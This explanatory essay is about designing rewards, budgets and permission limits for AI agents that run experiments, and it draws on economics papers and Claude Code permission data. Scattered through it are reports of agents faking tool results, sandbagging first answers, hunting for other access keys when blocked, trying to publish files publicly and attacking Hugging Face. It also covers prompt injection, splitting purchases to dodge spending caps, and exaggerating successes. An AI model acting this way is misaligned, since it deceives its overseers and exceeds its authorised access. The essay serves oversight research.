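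Training on the actual gains and losses would still favour this test. But an overseer who sees what each test achieved and then marks it only as good or bad will mark this one bad more often than good. Psychologists call this outcome bias. In experiments that Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, people rated the reasoning behind a decision more highly when the decision had turned out well, even though they knew what the decision maker had known at the time.

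Automatic rewards can make a similar mistake. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) gives the example of a search agent that had to find a date. Its first search returned documents about the wrong person, so the model's support for the right answer fell from 0.147 to 0.019, and the search scored −1.45. The next search found the right person but scored only +0.20. The first search would get the same score whether it was badly worded or was a sensible attempt with an unlucky result.

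Researchers have tried several remedies:

- *TreeHCA* (2026) treats a negative score as a reason to return to the point before the search and try alternatives. This can show whether a different search would have done better.
- Auzina and colleagues count every negative score as zero, which worked better in their experiments than leaving the scores unchanged. But it creates a loophole. An agent whose belief in the right answer falls from 50% to 10% and then recovers earns 2.32 bits for ending where it began.
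- *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) rewards a question for the information it should yield on average over the possible replies, and adds a reward for how the next few turns go. A well-chosen question therefore earns credit even if the actual reply is disappointing.

An overseer could apply the last remedy herself by writing down what each possible result would be worth before she sees the real one. This guards against outcome bias, but she again faces the difficulty of valuing a test in advance.

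### Pretending not to know

An agent that earns reward for improvement can earn more by starting badly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that creates messes to earn more reward for cleaning them up.

Something like this has happened in training. In *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model marks part of an image, then revises its answer, and earns a reward if the revision is better. When the researchers compared the revision only with the model's own first answer, the quality of the first answers fell towards zero. They prevented this by rewarding the first answer separately and counting an improvement only if the revision also beat another system's answer.

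The same arithmetic applies to the laser standard. An agent that knows the limit could act as though four values were equally likely, buy the standard, and appear to gain 2 bits. If the overseer also scores the agent's opening belief by log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer, pretending lowers that score by exactly 2 bits, which cancels the gain. The two rewards add up to a score for what the agent knows at the end, so the overseer could simply reward that and subtract the price of the tests. An agent that already knows the limit then gets the full reward without spending $225, and one that doesn't know it still has a reason to buy the standard.

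Another approach is to measure the gain with a different model. *CIGPO* (2026) uses a copy of the agent that stays fixed during training, and *TIPS* uses a separate teacher model. The agent can't make either model seem ignorant by changing its own beliefs. But the reward then measures what the other model learned. If that model doesn't know the legal limit, the agent earns a reward for buying the standard even when it already knows the limit, so its private uncertainty again has no effect on its reward.

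### Why outcomes bring back the incentive to cheat

Liang and colleagues worry that rating an action before its outcome is known rewards an agent for making the action look promising. The MONA researchers have the opposite worry, that a rating given after the outcome rewards the agent for reaching a good outcome by any means the overseer fails to notice. Simulated hindsight removes the incentive to mislead the overseer about the outcome, but not the incentive to reach a good outcome in a bad way. In MONA's loan application experiment, reward hacking returned once approval was based on trials of what happened next.

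The most obvious way to cheat with a test is to interfere with its result. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests that an AI system rewarded for novel scientific findings might search its data for a publishable pattern or falsify the data. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a crude version of this in one training setup, where a model that looked up facts in a database learned to write fake database results itself. When asked who directed *Inception*, it produced a list that included Barack Obama and Albert Einstein. The model that estimated the value of its actions couldn't distinguish the fake results from real ones.

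Rewarding good habits instead of results doesn't reliably avoid the problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that rewarded desirable behaviour as well as correct answers. Total reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The remedy was to give the behaviour rewards only when the answer was correct, which made them depend on the outcome again.

### Rewarding only what the agent learned

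An overseer could try to keep most of the protection by rewarding an agent for what it knows and ignoring what it achieves. An agent rewarded for knowing the legal limit has no direct reason to make the lidar sell well or to gain influence over the company. It also can't change the text of an existing standard.

Basing rewards on an agent's beliefs can also make forgery less attractive. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) concludes that such rewards can solve the problem of an agent tampering with the observations its reward depends on. An agent that fakes a measurement knows it is fake, so its belief about the world doesn't improve. But this works only if the overseer can read the agent's beliefs and those beliefs contain the information the task requires.

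This approach has two weaknesses. First, the agent may be able to influence the facts it is supposed to learn. If it is rewarded for knowing which of two designs will fail, it could damage one of them. Second, it may use harmful methods to find true answers. The break-in that Byrnes imagined and the attack on Hugging Face were both apparently attempts to find something out, so a reward for learning would have made them more attractive.

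Rewarding knowledge reduces the incentive to cheat but doesn't remove it. The method is safest when a question's answer is fixed, already known to someone else, and reachable only by harmless means, which is much more true of 20 Questions than of research.

The transfer from 20 Questions to other tasks suggests that a developer could reward information gain in games and simulations with known answers, where a hack can do little damage, and rely on stepwise approval for work in the real world. The agent would then bring a habit of asking useful questions to tasks where its overseer can't reward them accurately. However, Auzina and colleagues tested the transfer only with small models on simulated tasks. They also didn't train those models on approval afterwards, and that training could weaken the habit.

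## Approving a budget and limits instead of each test

An overseer who can't value tests in advance, and doesn't want to reward an agent for results, can instead decide how much the agent may spend and which systems it may touch, and let it choose the tests. The agent can then use any good habits it has learned, from 20 Questions or elsewhere, without her having to see the point of each test. Economists have studied similar arrangements between employers and employees, where the person who pays for an experiment often knows less about it than the person who runs it.

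### How interference weakens the search for information

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a boss and a subordinate who must choose one of several projects. Each can study the projects, and more effort gives a better chance of learning what they are worth. When the boss has the final say, she picks her favourite if she learns what the projects are worth. If only the subordinate learns this, she accepts his recommendation, because picking blindly could be worse.

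Suppose the subordinate's favourite project is worth 10 to him, and the boss's favourite is worth 4 to him on average. The boss has a 70% chance of learning about the projects herself. If she has the final say, his knowledge affects the choice only the other 30% of the time, so it is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 to him. If he has the final say, he gets 10 when he is informed. When he isn't, he relies on her advice and gets 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average. His knowledge is then worth 10 − 2.8 = 7.2 to him, so he studies harder. However, the boss loses control, because he will sometimes pick a project she likes less.

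More checking doesn't always have this effect. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ones where both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement, and closer checking makes the agent behave better. This suggests that an overseer can enforce a list of forbidden systems as strictly as she likes, while second-guessing the agent's choice of tests could leave it with less reason to learn anything.

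Who has the final say also affects what the subordinate tells the boss. If the boss can overrule him and their interests differ enough, he may hide facts that would help her investigate. A subordinate with the final say never loses by informing her, because her knowledge then affects the decision only when he has none. An agent that controls its own testing budget may therefore have less reason to misrepresent what it knows.

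Aghion and Tirole also describe a compromise they call contingent delegation. The subordinate starts work without permission, and the boss can stop it later, but at a high cost, so she does this only when the project is going badly wrong for her. The subordinate's initiative and the boss's control both fall between their levels under full delegation and under none. A testing budget with a review date works much the same way.

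### A deadline instead of a judgement

*Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (Guo, 2016) studies how much freedom to give an agent who knows more than the overseer about an idea's prospects but is keener to pursue it. The agent divides resources between a safe task and an uncertain one. The uncertain task produces successes at random times if the idea behind it is good and none if it is bad, so each month without a success makes the idea look worse. The overseer can see how the agent divides the resources and whether successes arrive, but she can't see the agent's initial belief about the idea or pay the agent to reveal it.

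In the simplest version, a single success proves that the idea is good. Guo shows that each party would then like to stop when the probability that the idea is good falls to

r / (r + (λ + r) × η)

Here r is the rate at which they discount the future, λ is how often a good idea succeeds, and η is how much more a good idea earns than the safe task, divided by what the safe task earns. Suppose r is 0.1 per month, λ is 0.4 per month, and η is 1 for the overseer and 3 for the agent. The overseer wants to stop when the probability falls to 17%, and the agent wants to continue until it falls to 6%.

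Guo finds that, under certain conditions, the best rule is a deadline. The agent may do as it likes before the deadline but must stop then if it has had no success. If the overseer thinks every initial belief is equally likely, the best deadline in this example is 6.8 months.

| Agent's initial belief that the idea is good | When the overseer would stop, if she knew this | When the agent would stop | When it stops under the deadline |
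|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 months | 3.3 months | 3.3 months |
| 50% | 4.0 months | 6.8 months | 6.8 months |
| 80% | 7.5 months | 10.2 months | 6.8 months |

The pessimistic agent experiments for longer than the overseer would like, and the optimistic one gets slightly too little time. But the optimistic agent still gets more time than the pessimistic one, and nobody has to verify what either believes. The overseer extends the deadline when encouraging results arrive. She has no reason to change the rule partway through, so the agent can rely on it.

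The agent in Guo's model can't hide a lack of effort. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) finds that when effort and ability are both hidden, the best contract makes less able agents stop experimenting too early.

An overseer who can make payments has another way to steer experiments. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2025) studies an agent that picks the option with the highest sum of its own estimated reward and the payment on offer. The overseer can't see these estimates, but she can raise the payment for an option until the agent takes it, which shows how far behind that option was. Over many rounds, her average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

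### Room for early failure

A budget will not encourage exploration if the overseer withdraws it after the first disappointing result. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) studies a worker who chooses between a familiar method and a new one in each of two periods. Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time. The new one is equally likely to have a success rate of 80% or 10%, so it averages 45%. If the worker tries the new method first and keeps it only if it succeeds, they can expect 1.05 successes over both periods, compared with 1 from using the familiar method twice.

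In Manso's model, the best contract for exploration pays nothing for success in the first period, because rewarding it would encourage the worker to use the familiar method, which is more likely to succeed at first. The contract pays for success in the second period, whether the worker succeeded or failed in the first, so a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who does the reverse.

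In this example, two successes in a row are better evidence of exploration than an early failure. Two successes are 1.3 times as likely if the worker tries the new method first, while an early failure is 1.1 times as likely. When a new method is so risky that early failure is the better evidence, the best contract may even pay for the failure. If the employer can't promise anything beyond the current period, in some cases no contract will get the worker to explore.

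Threatening to fire a worker who fails discourages laziness, but it also discourages exploration. In Manso's model, if neither exploring nor using the familiar method takes effort, the employer and worker have no conflict of interest and need no special contract.

Ederer and Manso tested the idea in a laboratory experiment where people ran a simulated lemonade stand. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80% of those whose contract tolerated early failure and rewarded later success finished with the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those paid for performance throughout.

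### Funding people, lotteries and golden tickets

Some research funders give scientists this kind of freedom. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American non-profit, chooses scientists rather than projects. *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding* explains that HHMI funds them for seven years or more, encourages them to take risks, and tolerates failure. An ordinary NIH grant gives a scientist less time to show results.

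Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared HHMI investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on NIH grants. They estimated that HHMI funding led to 39% more publications and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. The HHMI scientists also had 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than anything they had published before their appointment. One would expect both more hits and more flops from people who take larger risks.

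HHMI picks scientists it expects to do exceptionally well, so they might have outperformed their peers even without its support. To account for this, Azoulay and colleagues compared them with early-career prize winners, giving more weight to those whose records resembled the HHMI scientists' records. This comparison can't correct for promise that HHMI's judges noticed but publication records don't show. HHMI also provides generous funding, so some of the difference may come from money rather than freedom.

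NIH has tried something similar on a small scale. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes an NIH award that originally gave "no-strings-attached" grants to a few scientists with outstanding records, and now goes to scientists early in their careers. An overseer can check an AI agent's record more easily than a funder can check a young scientist's, because the overseer can run the same model on hundreds of practice projects with known answers before giving it a budget.

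Two other methods reduce the panel's influence without giving the applicant more discretion. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded some grants by lottery among proposals that pass a basic check. The Villum Foundation in Denmark has given individual reviewers a "golden ticket" to fund a proposal that the others dislike. There is little evidence so far on whether either method leads to more discoveries.

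Lotteries and golden tickets would also help an overseer less than a budget would. A lottery gives unpopular tests a chance, but it makes no use of what the agent knows. A golden ticket helps if one of several overseers understands a test, as might happen with the email to the bolt supplier, but not if only the agent knows why the test matters.

### Permission systems for AI agents

Developers of programming agents already use limits of this kind. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that confining Claude Code to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, cut permission requests in internal use by 84%. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that when the company introduced automatic checks in March 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file change and every command. It could read and search files without asking.

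Users approved 97% of these requests in August 2026, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they were already approving 93% in March. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the user has formal authority but the agent has real authority, because the user usually accepts its recommendations.

Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But in an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

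Users who tire of approving each step often remove the limits instead of setting better ones. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a standing permission for certain commands, and nearly all of these permissions were broad enough to allow almost anything. According to an Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, new users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%.

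The automatic mode sorts actions by the damage they could do. The agent can read and search files and edit the project's own files without a check. A second model examines most other actions, including shell commands and requests to websites, and blocks those that look destructive, leak information or go beyond what the user authorised. Nobody has to estimate what the agent will learn from a search, so the agent's private uncertainty doesn't prevent approval.

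The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the checker into a bad decision. An overseer who had to judge a test's value would find it hard to ignore the agent's reasons, because they may be the only evidence that the test is worthwhile. But she can usually check whether a test touches a forbidden system without knowing those reasons.

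In Anthropic's March tests, the system blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had gone too far. When blocked, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user to take over.

### A budget for the lidar project

Suppose the lidar has 100 parts, each with a proven design worth $5,000 and a new design worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A perfect test of a new design costs $1,000. The overseer gives each new design a 10% chance of working, while the agent, based on its evidence, gives 20 of them a 40% chance and the rest 2.5%. If the overseer considers the tests one at a time, she values each at $500 and refuses them all.

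She could instead approve this budget:

| Limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Number of tests | 20 |
| Cost ceiling | $20,000 in total and $1,500 for any one test |
| Allowed without asking | Reading project files, and tests on an enclosed laboratory bench |
| Requires approval | Messages to suppliers and purchases from new sellers |
| Excluded | Customer data, stored passwords, factory machines and other organisations' computers |
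| Review | After ten tests or 30 days, whichever comes first |

If the agent tests the 20 designs it puts at 40%, it gains an average of $1,000 per test after costs, or $20,000 in total. If it picks 20 designs at random, it loses an average of $500 per test, or $10,000 in total. Granting the whole budget is therefore worthwhile if the overseer thinks the agent has more than a one-in-three chance of choosing well, even if she can't tell which tests are good. If every test turns out to be useless, she loses $20,000.

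The review after ten tests improves these odds. An agent that chooses well should find about four working designs in ten tests, while random choice should find about one. Finding three or more is about 12 times as likely if the agent chooses well than if it chooses at random (83% compared with 7%). If none of the ten works, the agent is almost certainly not choosing well, and the overseer can stop with half the money unspent. But the new design fails in 60% of even well-chosen tests, so an overseer who cancelled the budget after one failure would usually cancel a good budget.

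She only has to judge the pattern of results, which is much easier than valuing each test in advance. If the results are good, she can extend the budget, much as Guo's overseer extends the deadline. She should also repeat a few of the tests herself, because an agent that wants a larger budget has a reason to exaggerate its successes.

### Leaks, accumulated risk and misuse

Even reading can lead to serious damage. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent that couldn't log in to a system began searching configuration files for other access keys instead of asking for permission. In another, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public website. A web search can also reveal a secret design if the agent includes too much of it in the query.

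An attacker may also try to take control of the agent by hiding instructions in a document or web page that it reads. The programmer Simon Willison worries more about this than about accidental damage. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its models when automatic checks were on. The attackers had developed their methods against an older Anthropic model, so attacks designed for the newer models might succeed.

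Small tests can also add up to a large risk. If each test has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious accident, 20 tests have about a 2% chance of causing at least one. If 50 agents each have a budget of 20 tests, the chance rises to 63%, so somebody has to set a limit for all the agents together. An agent could also split a $6,000 experiment into four purchases of $1,500 to stay below the limit for a single test, although the limit on its total spending would still apply.

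The most serious problem is an agent with aims of its own. It could say it is buying computing power for a simulation and then use the computers for something else. A cost ceiling limits how much money it can waste but not how much harm it can do with what it buys. Contingent delegation works only if the overseer can stop a project before the harm is done, and once a secret has leaked it is too late.

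The excluded systems therefore need technical barriers. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from each other when they attacked Hugging Face, and a written list of forbidden computers would probably not have stopped them. A budget allows tests that the overseer doesn't understand, so it is safe only if the worst test within its limits is tolerable.

### An agent that cares only about approval

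All three economic models assume that the agent has an interest in what happens. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate benefits from some projects more than others and finds study tiring. Guo's agent wants success more than the overseer does. Manso's worker wants wages and dislikes effort. An AI agent may not find study tiring, but if it learned from outcomes, interference can still affect its training. If the overseer regularly overrules the agent's choices, the information it gathered doesn't affect the result, so training on outcomes doesn't give it an incentive to gather that information.

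Guo's deadline works because a pessimistic agent stops early of its own accord, but an agent that learned only from approval cares only about its ratings and has no reason to stop early or to continue. In the lidar example, it may choose no better than at random, in which case the budget loses $10,000 on average. A budget prevents refusal but does not fix non-selection, so it best suits an agent that has already learned to choose good tests some other way and needs approval only to run them.

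The overseer could also rate the agent's whole period of work at the review, which amounts to Lindner's larger steps. Training could then credit a test whose result arrived in time to improve the design, but the agent would have up to 30 days to carry out a multi-step hack. Tighter limits on what the agent can touch let the overseer safely wait longer before rating its work.
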